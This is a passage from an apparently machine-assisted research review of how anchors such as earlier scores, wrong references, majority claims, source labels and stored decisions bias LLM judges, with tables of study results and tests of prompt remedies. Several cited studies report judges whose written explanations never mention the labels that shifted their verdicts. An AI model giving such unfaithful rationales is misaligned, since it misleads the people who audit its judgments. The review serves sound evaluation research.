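It makes sense for a label to matter more when the cases are alike. If a reviewer has refunded three customers with almost the same complaint, refunding a fourth is consistent. A decision about a different complaint is much less relevant. But the label effect can still do harm, because a wrongly recorded decision on a nearly identical case influences the judge as much as a correct one.

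With cases from other requests, labels also seemed to matter mainly on requests that DeepSeek approved at least some of the time. In a separate test, which included requests from outside the original 65, the label effect was 13.1 points on requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved, 9.8 on those it always approved, and −0.3 on those it always denied.

The researchers also tried 24 cases whose answers followed from simple arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase. DeepSeek got 93.8% right with correctly labelled past cases and 81.2% with wrongly labelled ones, but that gap could be due to chance. It got 79.9% right without past cases, so the wrong labels did not visibly lower its accuracy.

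### What decides the direction

The past-cases study suggests that two opposing effects explain the puzzle. A recorded verdict pulls the next judgment toward itself, strongly when the two items are nearly identical. The content of other items pushes the judgment away, particularly when those items are strong, and even when they are less similar. When a prompt contains both, the larger effect determines the direction. Near-copies with correct verdicts produce net assimilation. With cases from another request, the content has more effect than the verdicts, so correct verdicts should leave a net contrast.

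This fits the threshold priming results. The opening passages answered the same query as the later ones but weren't copies of them, so the judge's scores for them should have pulled the later scores only weakly. It also fits the experiments with earlier scores, where judges mostly assimilated. In those experiments, the number or label was for the response being judged, and there was no other item to compare it with.

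One test by Yao and colleagues is closer to an ordinary conversation. DeepSeek itself decided three clear-cut cases before the close call. These cases either all deserved approval or all deserved denial, and DeepSeek decided every one correctly. Approval of the close call was 9.4 points lower after the approvals than after the denials, as the explanation predicts, but the interval (−26.8 to 5.4) includes zero. AMEL would support the explanation if its stated definition is right, but would count against it if Temkit's interpretation is right.

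Closeness to the decision boundary predicts the size of a shift but not its direction. Undecided items shifted most in AMEL, and new batches changed far more decisions on harm and grading than on star ratings. Yao and colleagues chose close calls, so their averages overstate the effect across all the requests a company receives.

The explanation rests mainly on one study of approval decisions, in which only DeepSeek received cases from other requests. No one has yet varied the earlier scores and the earlier responses separately for a judge of model outputs and recorded the direction of the shift. The Llama 2 70B results are another reason for caution, because the longer batches contained more strong passages but showed no clear contrast.

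### What is known about pairs

Searches for this topic found no pairwise experiment that varied earlier turns about other pairs. Dutta and Moharir (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Stability vs. Manipulability*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to judge 100 pairs of responses, then continued each conversation about the same pair. The judges rarely changed their verdicts when a neutral message asked them to reconsider, but 49% of verdicts reversed when the message argued for the response the judge had rejected.

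That figure alone doesn't show that the judges followed the argument, because any reversal had to be in its favour. In a second test, the message supported one of the two responses regardless of the first verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they picked the supported response 1.8 points less often than after the neutral message. So reversals must have gone against the message about as often as with it. The two tests are hard to reconcile, because if the messages had worked as well as in the first test, about a quarter of the verdicts should have moved toward the supported response.

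The pointwise results give some idea of how earlier pairs might affect the judge. If excellent responses in earlier pairs make the judge stricter with both current responses, the shift cancels out when it compares them. The shift would matter if the earlier pairs resembled only one of the current responses, for instance if they all contained long, careful explanations and only Response A did too.

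A series of verdicts for the first response could also make the judge favour that position. This effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary position bias without swapping the order of the current pair while keeping the history the same. Labelled pairs that closely resemble the current one would probably influence the judge most. Retrieval systems, including the one Liu and colleagues used to bring their judges closer to human preferences, are designed to find such pairs. Switching the recorded winners while leaving the responses unchanged would test this influence directly.

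## Whether the anchor changes the assessment or only the verdict

A changed verdict doesn't show whether the anchor also changed the judge's assessment. To find out, researchers have looked at how a judge rates one fixed answer under different conditions, the probabilities behind its verdict, and the explanations it writes.

### Ratings of one fixed answer

In the pointwise experiment by Guerra and colleagues, judges rated each revised answer with and without the discussion that preceded it. The six people in the discussion all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split three to three. The prompt didn't indicate who was right.

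The researchers fitted this equation to the ratings:

μ = α(θ − β) + γd

The higher μ is, the more likely the judge is to give a high rating. θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge can see the discussion, and d is 1 if all six people are right, −1 if all six are wrong, and 0 if they are split. Each judge has its own γ, which measures its reaction to the discussion. If γ is positive, the judge rates the same answer higher when all six people are right and lower when all six are wrong.

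The values of γ for the four open judges were:

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Suppose an answer to one of them has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or 5 when the judge sees no discussion. With Mistral, whose exact value was +0.637, the chance would be 65% after a discussion in which the six people were right and 35% after one in which they were wrong. With Gemma, the chances would be 42% and 58%, respectively. GPT-4o (−0.096) and GPT-5.4-mini (−0.172), which rated only TruthfulQA answers, moved in the same direction as Gemma. Their values come from separate fits on part of the data, so their sizes aren't comparable with the others.

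The four open judges' values on TruthfulQA average 0.02. A panel's mean alone could therefore show little effect from the discussion even when most of its judges reacted to it. Every value in the table kept its sign when the researchers left out judges' ratings of answers from their own model family, so favouritism toward that family doesn't explain the pattern.

A judge that distrusts any answer to come out of a discussion full of errors would have a positive γ, but a judge that rewards agreement with the six people probably would too. The equation can't separate the two because it doesn't record whether the answer matches what the six said. Suppose all six claim that swallowed gum stays in the body, and one revised answer repeats the claim while another rejects it. A judge that rewards agreement would raise the first rating and lower the second, but d is −1 for both, so the equation can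 only fit a shift in one direction. The estimate then depends on how many revised answers repeat the falsehood. Most apparently don't, since even after six wrong statements the average endorsement of the falsehood was only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that rewards agreement would therefore lower more ratings than it raised, which would probably make its γ positive, like Mistral's.

Negative values are just as ambiguous. They may reflect a contrast effect, in which an answer looks better beside six wrong statements and worse beside six good ones. Or the judge may recognise the falsehood and give extra credit to answers that don't repeat it. Guerra and colleagues already measured how similar each answer was to the six statements, so adding that similarity to the equation would help separate these explanations.

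The equation also has no term for an effect common to all three kinds of discussion. If Qwen had lowered every rating whenever a discussion was present, its γ could still be close to zero.

An effect through assessment could also go undetected. Six correct statements might work like a reference answer, raising the ratings of good answers and lowering those of bad ones. That would change α, which the equation keeps the same with and without the discussion. Letting α vary between the two conditions would be a simple way to look for this effect.

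### Probabilities behind the verdict

Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reading these probabilities where the verdict appears can reveal a shift too small to change the verdict.

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured the probabilities that GPT-4.1, as a pointwise judge, gave to the first digit of its score for a creative-writing response, which they had selected because it was likely to show a strong effect. Without an anchor, the probability was 93% for 5 and 7% for 4. When the prompt included an earlier score and the other revision metadata, the probability of 4 rose to practically 100%, whether the earlier score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. The researchers call this pattern "threshold-like" because adding the metadata changed the probabilities, but the value of the earlier score seemed not to matter.

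The first digit is a coarse measure, though, because the judge could also give decimals. Suppose GPT-4.1 had moved a quarter of the way from 5 toward each of the four earlier scores. It would have given 4.0, 4.25, 4.5 and about 4.7. These all begin with 4 and average 4.37, close to GPT-4.1's actual average of 4.36. The first digit therefore can't show whether the judge lowered its scores by a fixed amount or moved them toward the earlier score. The average score at each earlier value would show this. A note that the response was a revision, with no number, lowered the average from 5.00 to 4.80, so part of the drop didn't depend on the earlier score.

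On a summarization task, the earlier score did affect the judge's score. GPT-4.1's score fell from 4.25 without an anchor to an average of 3.82 with one, and it rose by 0.267 points for each extra point in the earlier score. If the judge moved 26.7% of the way toward earlier scores averaging about 2.5, its score would fall by 0.47. The actual fall was 0.43, so a pull toward the earlier score could account for nearly all of it.

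These two results are compatible. They come from different texts, and one measures a digit while the other measures a whole score, but a pull of about a quarter fits both. With a slope of 0.267, two equally good responses with earlier scores of 1.5 and 3.5 would end up about half a point apart.

The same probe found much smaller effects in three Llama models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the score fell by 0.12 and the probability of the most likely first digit fell from 99.5% to 97.7%. The scores and probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed. Because the presence of an earlier score had almost no effect on these two models, the fact that its value made no difference is not evidence of a threshold.

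Temkit describes the shift in AMEL as continuous, while Kapetanovic and colleagues use "threshold-like" for the way the score depends on the anchor's value. The two descriptions could both be true of the same judge, because Temkit means that the probabilities themselves move, rather than that a tiny change tips borderline answers. On the code-review items, the probability of "yes" without a history was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and the rise after both kinds of history was spread over many items.

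The closest equivalent in AMEL to a larger anchor is a longer history, and its effect depended on the model. For GPT-4.1 Nano, 50 turns had about the same effect on the probabilities as five. For Llama, 50 turns raised the probability of "yes" further than five did, by 0.04 with mostly "no" histories and 0.13 with mostly "yes" ones.

Temkit also tested whether a history affects the judge's choice of word or the judgment behind it. It reworded the question to "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" meant approval. An effect that stayed with the word "no" would bypass assessment, because the word now expressed the opposite opinion of the code. On GPT-4.1 Nano, histories of mostly "no" had 1.41 times the effect of histories of mostly "yes" with the original question, and 1.12 times with the reworded one. For Llama, the ratio went from 1.11 to 0.98. None of these ratios was distinguishable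 from 1, so the test was inconclusive.

Output probabilities would also make it easier to test whether an anchor shifts the log-odds equally on every item, as it should if it bypasses the assessment. They show a change even on clear cases, where repeated verdicts hardly vary. Neither study compared the shift across items or used pairs. A pairwise version would record the probabilities of "A" and "B" for each pair, with and without the anchor.

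### Where in the network an anchor acts

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to study anchoring in a language model. In this method, the experimenter runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies the internal values at one layer from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the layer carries information that affects the output. The researchers found that anchoring acted mainly in the early layers, and they call the effect shallow.

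The finding doesn't establish that anchors bypass deeper evaluation. Whatever the early layers pick up can influence all the later ones, including any that assess a response. The tasks were also estimation questions with no response to assess, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether an anchor changes the assessment or bypasses it.

Patching could help if someone applied it to a judge. The experimenter would copy internal values only at the words of the response in one test, and only at the words of the anchor in another. If the anchor influences the verdict by changing how the model represents the response, patching the response's words should remove much of that influence.

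An easier check is to move the anchor from before both responses to after them and see how much the verdicts change. Most language models represent each word using only the text before it, so an anchor placed after the responses can't alter how the model represents them. It can still alter which parts of them the model uses to reach a verdict.

### Explanations written after the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) distinguishes two effects that an irrelevant label can have on a judge when the texts stay the same. In outcome anchoring, the label changes how likely each verdict is. In rationale anchoring, it changes measurable features of the judge's explanation. Either effect can occur without the other. A label may reverse the verdict while the judge still defends it with its usual remarks about clarity, or it may change the reasons the judge gives but not the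 verdict.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged summaries in pairs. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, written by the same language model. The prompt attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program that extracts sentences from the source. Another version swapped the labels, and a third used a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

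With one arrangement of the labels, all the net movement in the verdicts was toward the paraphrase with the language-model label, but almost none of it was when the labels were swapped. Neither paraphrase was better, so a judge that followed the labels should have followed them both times. The judges may instead have favoured one paraphrase, or its place in the prompt, once labels appeared. The measure also gives the share of the movement that went toward the label, not how much movement there was, so a score of 100% could come from a few verdicts.

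The results on explanations are hard to interpret too. Where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues report that the labels changed the explanations by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, two explanations that far apart would be closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, which is implausible when they defend the same verdict on the same summaries. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. Either way, a trivial edit to the prompt might have changed the explanations just as much, and the experiment did not test this.

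In another version, the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels and then learned the original ones. Between 76% and 85% of verdicts changed. The changes may reflect strong outcome anchoring, but some judges change their verdicts when simply asked to reconsider, and no condition tested for this by repeating the question with the labels unchanged. These numbers are therefore less useful than the distinction between outcomes and rationales.

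Two related papers counted how often judges mention the label. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt stated who had written each response (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or when (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

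GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 58% and 42%. Labels giving an answer's source usually had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's preference for the first answer fell from 62% to 44% when the "expert" label moved from that answer to the other, which had been labeled "unknown source". Some of the other differences were a net change of only 3 to 5 verdicts out of 100, which could be chance. None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label, and they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

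Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. (GPT-4o's figures for the date labels are the same in both papers, so the later one is not an independent replication for that judge.) The table covers the pairs of stories. Each shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first story when the labels swapped places:

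| Judge | Date: shift | Date: explanations that mention it | Education: shift | Education: explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

In the most striking case, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and none of its explanations mentioned a date.

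The title is a little too strong, however. On the everyday questions, 46% of Gemma's explanations and 57% of Qwen's mentioned the date, and their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning a cue evidently didn't stop the judges from using it. For education, the same two judges mentioned the label in 58% and 76% of their explanations.

Some judges also mentioned a label that had no visible effect. On the everyday questions, 46% of Qwen's explanations and 25% of Gemma's referred to the author's ethnicity, but swapping those labels moved the judges' choices by −3 and 0 points. Anyone who audits a judge by searching its explanations for suspicious words will therefore miss some cues that affected its choices and flag others that didn't.

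### Why silence doesn't prove a bypass

Suppose a judge compares two answers, one labeled as dating from 1950. The judge checks that answer for outdated science, decides that its account of the atom is too simple, and explains only that the other answer is more accurate, without mentioning the date. The label changed the assessment, and the verdict followed from the assessment. A judge that simply picked the newer answer and then looked for something to praise could give the same explanation.

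The prompts also discouraged any mention of the labels. Both studies that counted mentions asked the judge to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, and the prompt for the everyday questions told it to consider correctness and clarity. An author's education isn't a quality of the response, so a judge that follows these instructions has reason to leave it out.

Another problem is that both studies require the judge to give its choice before its reason, and Tapwal and colleagues' standard prompt does the same. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it.

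The content of the explanation might be more informative than whether it mentions the cue. An experimenter could ask other judges, who haven't seen the label, whether the response really has each fault the judge names. If the label led the judge to find real faults, the others should often confirm them. Invented or trivial faults would suggest that the verdict came before the reasons given for it.

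### Reasoning written before the verdict

The reasoning a model writes before its verdict can affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues examined this reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B for pairs with a false majority claim, and include one condensed example.

The question is what Captain Corelli has a passion for. Both answers give music and romance, but Answer A adds that this is evident from the context. The prompt includes a claim that 90% of people believe A is better, while the dataset's label favours B. The judge's reasoning begins with the observation that both answers contain the same facts. The 90% figure comes next, "suggesting I'm missing something". The reasoning then returns to A, now described as providing context and claiming evidence, and ends with the conclusion that A is better supported.

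Wang and colleagues interpret this as conformity that looks like independent judgment. Taken at face value, though, the example shows the majority claim changing the verdict by changing the assessment. The claim led the judge to look again and apply a new criterion, which then determined the verdict. But the 90% figure may instead have settled the verdict immediately, with the remarks about context only justifying it.

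Stopping the reasoning early would help decide between these readings. Tapwal and colleagues mention early answering as an existing test of whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer. Here, the experimenter would cut the text just after the 90% figure and ask for a verdict at once. If the model already chose A, the later remarks about context weren't necessary for that verdict. If it chose A only after writing them, they probably contributed.

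In a second example, unlike the first, the anchor appears to bypass the assessment and change only the verdict. The prompt asks a history question with ten options and quotes an invented Harvard professor in support of a wrong one. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 finds evidence in the source text against the professor's answer, but chooses that answer anyway because of who gave it.

Both examples are summaries that the researchers picked as illustrations, and the paper doesn't report how many traces followed either course. The examples make it plausible that an anchor can sway one model in both ways, but they can't show which is more common. Even a complete count would cover only the model's written reasoning, which may leave out something that influenced the model.

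### The likely route for each anchor

No single method settles the question, but the best evidence often comes from how an anchor affects accuracy. An anchor that shifts the verdict regardless of what the responses say can't help a judge find the better one if their order varies and the shift is unrelated to quality. Correct references raised accuracy in pairwise tests averaged over both orders, so they must have worked at least partly through assessment. The effect of a wrong reference depends on whether a response matches it, so the judge is still comparing the responses' content, but against a false standard.

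For majority claims, the evidence leans toward a change in the verdict alone. False claims pulled several judges well below 50% accuracy on preference pairs, and closer reading alone shouldn't have lowered accuracy that far. Judges also reacted about equally to small and large majorities. But a biased search for merits in the popular response could produce the same fall in accuracy, and the Corelli example looks like such a search.

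It is harder to tell whether earlier scores change the assessment or only the verdict. When GPT-4.1 repeated the wrong labels in the compliance data, it may have copied them, or the labels may have changed how it interpreted the messages.

In the approval experiments, the effect of recorded decisions depended heavily on how closely the past cases resembled the request, so it wasn't a fixed shift regardless of content. The facts of those cases had an effect even when the decisions were left out and the model had none to copy.

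The ratings in the last column are for the evidence about the route. The evidence that the anchor has any effect is often much stronger.

| Anchor | Judging format | Likely route | Evidence about the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference | Single responses and pairs | Mostly through assessment | Strong: judges become better at telling good responses from bad ones |
| Wrong reference | Single responses and pairs | Through assessment, using a false standard | Fairly strong: the effect depends on whether the response matches the reference |
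| Earlier score | Single responses | Unclear; perhaps a direct pull toward the number or label | Weak: the probability tests cover a few texts and have no control with an irrelevant number |
| Majority verdict | Mostly pairs | Probably a bypass in part | Moderate: accuracy falls below chance and the size of the majority hardly matters, but one reasoning example suggests reassessment |
| Earlier decisions | Single requests | Probably a push toward the recorded decision, stronger when the cases are alike | Weak: labels clearly matter, but the model may treat them as evidence about the policy |
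| Facts of earlier cases | Single requests | Probably through assessment, by comparison or a higher standard | Moderate: the effect appears without labels, but in only two models |

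## Tests of prompt and rubric changes

A new instruction can raise a judge's scores without weakening the anchor. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, its average score for one anchored response rose from 3.82 to 4.04. But the response's score without an anchor also rose, from 4.25 to 4.50, so the gap stayed about the same (0.43 points before and 0.46 after). The anchored scores alone would have suggested that the instruction removed half of the anchor's effect. Testing a remedy therefore requires scores from both the old and new prompts, each with and without the anchor.

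The tests that follow are all pointwise, although one of them compares the scores of four responses to pick a winner.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two prompt changes on a single summarization text. One added a warning at the end of the prompt for GPT-4.1 to judge only by the rubric and ignore the attempt number and earlier score. The other used chain of thought, requiring the judge to assess each criterion separately, with evidence from the response, before giving a score. For each prompt, they ran the judge 100 times without an anchor and 100 times with each of four earlier scores between 1 and 3.9.

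| Prompt | Score without anchor | Score with anchor | Shift | Change per extra point in the earlier score | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | none |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 6.2% |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | 17.7% |

The warning didn't reduce the shift, and the slight increase could be chance. But with the warning, the shift no longer depended on the value of the earlier score, and the response lost about 0.46 points whether that score was 1 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have ignored the number, as instructed, but still marked the response down for having failed once.

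That partial success could help someone comparing two revised drafts that both have earlier scores. With the warning, both would lose the same amount even if those scores differed, so their order wouldn't change. If only one draft has an earlier score, the warning doesn't reduce its disadvantage.

Chain of thought enlarged the shift by almost half because it raised the unanchored score by 0.21 points, while the average anchored score hardly changed. The judge also became more sensitive to the anchor's value. If the relation is linear, an earlier score of 1 would lower the response's score to about 3.1, while an earlier score of 3.9 would leave it near 4.5, about the same as with no anchor.

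The same two instructions had different effects on the compliance messages, where the anchor was a wrong label. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels:

| Prompt | Classifier had been right: no label | Classifier had been right: wrong label shown | Classifier had been wrong: no label | Classifier had been wrong: its label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
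| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 22.5% |
| Chain of thought | 68.0% | 62.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% |

On the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the warning cut the accuracy loss from 7.8 points to zero, with an interval from −5.0 to 4.6. GPT-4.1 still changed seven of its 163 correct verdicts to the wrong label in the prompt, compared with 17 of 167 under the standard prompt, but improvements in other verdicts offset these errors.

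The warning worked less well on the messages that the classifier had got wrong. Showing the label still led to a drop of 7.2 points, compared with 10.4 without the warning. These wrong labels were the classifier's real mistakes, which GPT-4.1 often made even without seeing the label, whereas the researchers had picked the other wrong labels at random. A believable wrong label may be harder to ignore, as a believable wrong reference is.

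Across the 441 verdicts in both groups, wrong labels reduced the number GPT-4.1 got right by 40 with the standard prompt, 44 with chain of thought and 16 with the warning. Chain of thought did not reduce the anchoring, but with the wrong labels showing, GPT-4.1 still got slightly more verdicts right with it than with the standard prompt (187 against 175), because it helped GPT-4.1 find the classifier's errors.

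The warning may have worked better on labels than on scores because it mainly stops the judge from copying the value it sees. Copying would account for most of a label's influence, but with a numerical score the judge can also mark the response down in general. A choice between three categories has no equivalent.

### Instructions to follow a swapped reference

When a judge's task is to check agreement with a reference, the reference should decide the verdict, so the remedy has to strengthen the reference's influence. Lee and colleagues tested four prompting methods on GPT-4o with their swapped references. The first was a stricter instruction to base the verdict only on the reference. The second added worked examples with swapped references, the third used chain of thought, and the fourth took a majority vote over several chain-of-thought runs.

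The figures below are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, when a swapped reference replaced the original. For example, with plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% under the standard prompt.

| Swap and dataset | Standard | Stricter instruction | Worked examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, NQ-Open | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
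| Random, SciQ | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Random, PopQA | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Random, FreshQA | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| Plausible, NQ-Open | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Plausible, SciQ | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| Plausible, PopQA | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Plausible, FreshQA | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Only the stricter instruction helped in all eight tests. It cut the drops for random swaps by about a third but barely reduced those for plausible swaps. Chain of thought helped with every set of plausible swaps but hurt with random swaps on every dataset except PopQA. Reasoning lets GPT-4o work out that an absurd reference is wrong, and the model then disregards it. Random swaps may have been less harmful on PopQA because it consists largely of "who" questions, where another person's name still makes sense as an answer.

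Errors in real answer keys are mostly plausible, so the results for plausible swaps are the better guide for most users. Those results favour chain of thought. Lee and colleagues didn't test chain of thought together with the stricter instruction, which would be the obvious next test. The worked examples made GPT-4o worse on every set of plausible swaps, even though they showed the same kind of case it had to judge.

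Changing the whole grading template could matter more than any of these additions. With a template from earlier research on question answering, GPT-4o's drops on SciQ were 74.3 and 44.0 points. These figures are all differences, so a prompt could in principle produce a smaller drop by lowering performance with the original references.

The stricter instruction would be a mistake for a judge meant to decide whether a response is true. The prompt in *No Free Labels* already instructed judges to trust the reference, and most of them rejected correct answers because they followed that instruction.

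### Rubric order and score labels

Li and colleagues changed the layout of the rubric while keeping its content. The usual rubric describes the scores from 1 up to 5. They listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or kept the usual order and replaced the numbers with letters (A to E) or Roman numerals. The table gives the share of scores on BiGGen Bench that differed from those under the usual rubric:

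| Judge | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, listing the rubric from 5 to 1 changed more scores than adding a full-mark reference did. Some rubric changes improved the judges' agreement with human scores. The reversed order raised the correlation with human scores for all five judges on BiGGen Bench, but by no more than 0.03, and lowered it for two of them on FLASK. Using letters as score labels improved agreement for DeepSeek-V3 on both benchmarks but reduced it for Qwen3-8B. Roman numerals improved GPT-4o's agreement slightly, but lowered Mistral's rank correlation on FLASK from 0.49 to 0.40.

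Li and colleagues recommend deliberately departing from the conventional layout, for instance by using a descending rubric or letter grades. The gains are too small and uneven to support a general rule, but they give developers a reason to compare a few layouts on their own judge.

These tests show that a rubric's layout affects scores, but they don't show whether any layout weakens an anchor, because none of the prompts contained a reference answer or an earlier score. It is also unclear whether a more detailed rubric would weaken an anchor. Kapetanovic and colleagues used different rubrics for creative writing, factual questions and the other tasks, but the texts differed too, so the rubric's effect can't be isolated. A proper test would have a judge score the same responses with a brief rubric and with a detailed one, each with and without the anchor. A detailed rubric might help by giving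 the judge a firmer basis for its score than an earlier score, or it might just add criteria on which to mark a response down.

### A scored example as a deliberate anchor

Developers sometimes add an anchor on purpose by showing the judge a scored example so that it uses the scale consistently. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each question with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave each response a score from 1 to 10, and its judgment counted as accurate only if the correct response scored higher than the other three.

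Lail and Markham tested giving the judge an example response to another question, with the score GPT-5.4 had given it in a single earlier run. They also tested adding a one-sentence criterion for the type of question, which contained no anchor. For maths, the criterion was that the reasoning should be valid and the final answer right.

| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, average of eight runs |
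|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good response with its score | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A poor response with its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An example from another type of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| One-sentence criterion, no example | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The examples added between 0.7 and 2.1 points with one run per response but made no real difference with eight. An example about a different type of question worked about as well as one from the same type, so the examples apparently helped the judge with the scale rather than the subject.

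Eight runs without an example cost 5.0 times as much as one run. Adding the poor example raised that to 5.6 times, while adding the criterion instead raised it only to 5.3 times and gave better results. Using both lowered accuracy to 82.6%, though the drop could be due to chance.

Accuracy here depends only on which of the four responses scores highest. If the example lowered all four scores by a point, the result would usually stay the same, so the test can't show whether a calibration example is safe to use with an acceptance threshold. It may not be, since Li and colleagues began their research after a single 4-point example had shifted their judge's scores for unrelated responses.

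### Judging many items in a row

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving the judge a personality reduces threshold priming, in which strong or weak passages early in a batch affect the scores of later ones. Psychologists have linked some traits, such as openness, to weaker cognitive biases. The researchers had a language model write ten personality prompts, one for a high and one for a low level of each "Big Five" trait, and tested them with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models. The eight set-ups varied the batch length and the relevance of the later passages. A personality counted as helping in a set-up if it narrowed the gap between scores given after strong passages and scores given after weak ones, compared with using no personality prompt.

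High agreeableness helped both Llama models in all eight set-ups and GPT-3.5 in none. Low neuroticism had the most consistent results across models, helping each one in six of eight set-ups. Across all ten personalities and three models, the gap shrank in 136 of 240 comparisons (57%), compared with the roughly half expected by chance if the instructions had no effect. For GPT-3.5, it shrank in only 27 of 80, so a personality chosen at random would more likely have made the gap worse.

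These counts don't show how much the gap shrank, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the scores became more accurate. A judge that gave every passage a 2 would have no gap. Low conscientiousness, the trait of a careless assessor, tied for the best total, so some of these prompts may have worked by making the judge less discerning. All three models are also old now.

Another proposal is to mix good and bad items so that no long run of one verdict builds up. Temkit had three small models judge 21 items in one conversation, so each model's answers became its history. In one version, the clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones, while the other version mixed them.

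In the sorted version, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. The items got worse in the same order, so a judge with no memory would have produced much the same rise, which Temkit calls drift. In the mixed version the answers showed no trend, but they shifted by 0.46 standard deviations compared with judging each item alone. The shift in the sorted version was only 0.07 and could be chance. The test therefore gives little support to mixing as a remedy. This agrees with Temkit's main experiment, where an evenly split history also shifted the verdicts.

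Temkit mainly recommends judging each item in a fresh conversation. This removes the influence of earlier items by definition, since the baseline in these experiments is a fresh conversation. It costs more, because a batch can reuse text the model has already processed. If the budget doesn't cover this for every item, Temkit suggests reserving fresh conversations for items where the model's token probabilities show that it is undecided. Tracking the running share of "yes" answers is a cheaper safeguard, but that share also changes when the items get better or worse.

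### Checking stored decisions before showing them

Past cases show how people have applied the policy, so a system that retrieves them can't always leave them out. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model can correct wrong decisions in the archive. Before DeepSeek received a past case, a "verifier" model decided that case again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the stored one. The verifier was either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5. To reduce computation, another version screened the three retrieved cases together and rechecked only those where its decision was uncertain or the search had found an especially close match.

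The archive held 468 cases under invented policies. In the main comparison, a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong, either at random or among the cases that the search was most likely to retrieve. The table shows how far the wrong decisions pulled DeepSeek's verdicts on new requests in their own direction, in percentage points, compared with an archive that had no errors:

| What DeepSeek saw | Errors at random | Errors in the likeliest cases |
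|---|---|---|
| Decisions as stored | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Decisions by a verifier | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| Facts only, no decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |

By this measure the verifiers removed most of the damage, but Yao and colleagues added this analysis after the main one. In the main analysis, which also counted the verifier's own mistakes, they had planned to cut the shift in verdicts by at least 70%. The four versions cut it by 31% to 50%, and none of those reductions was distinguishable from zero.

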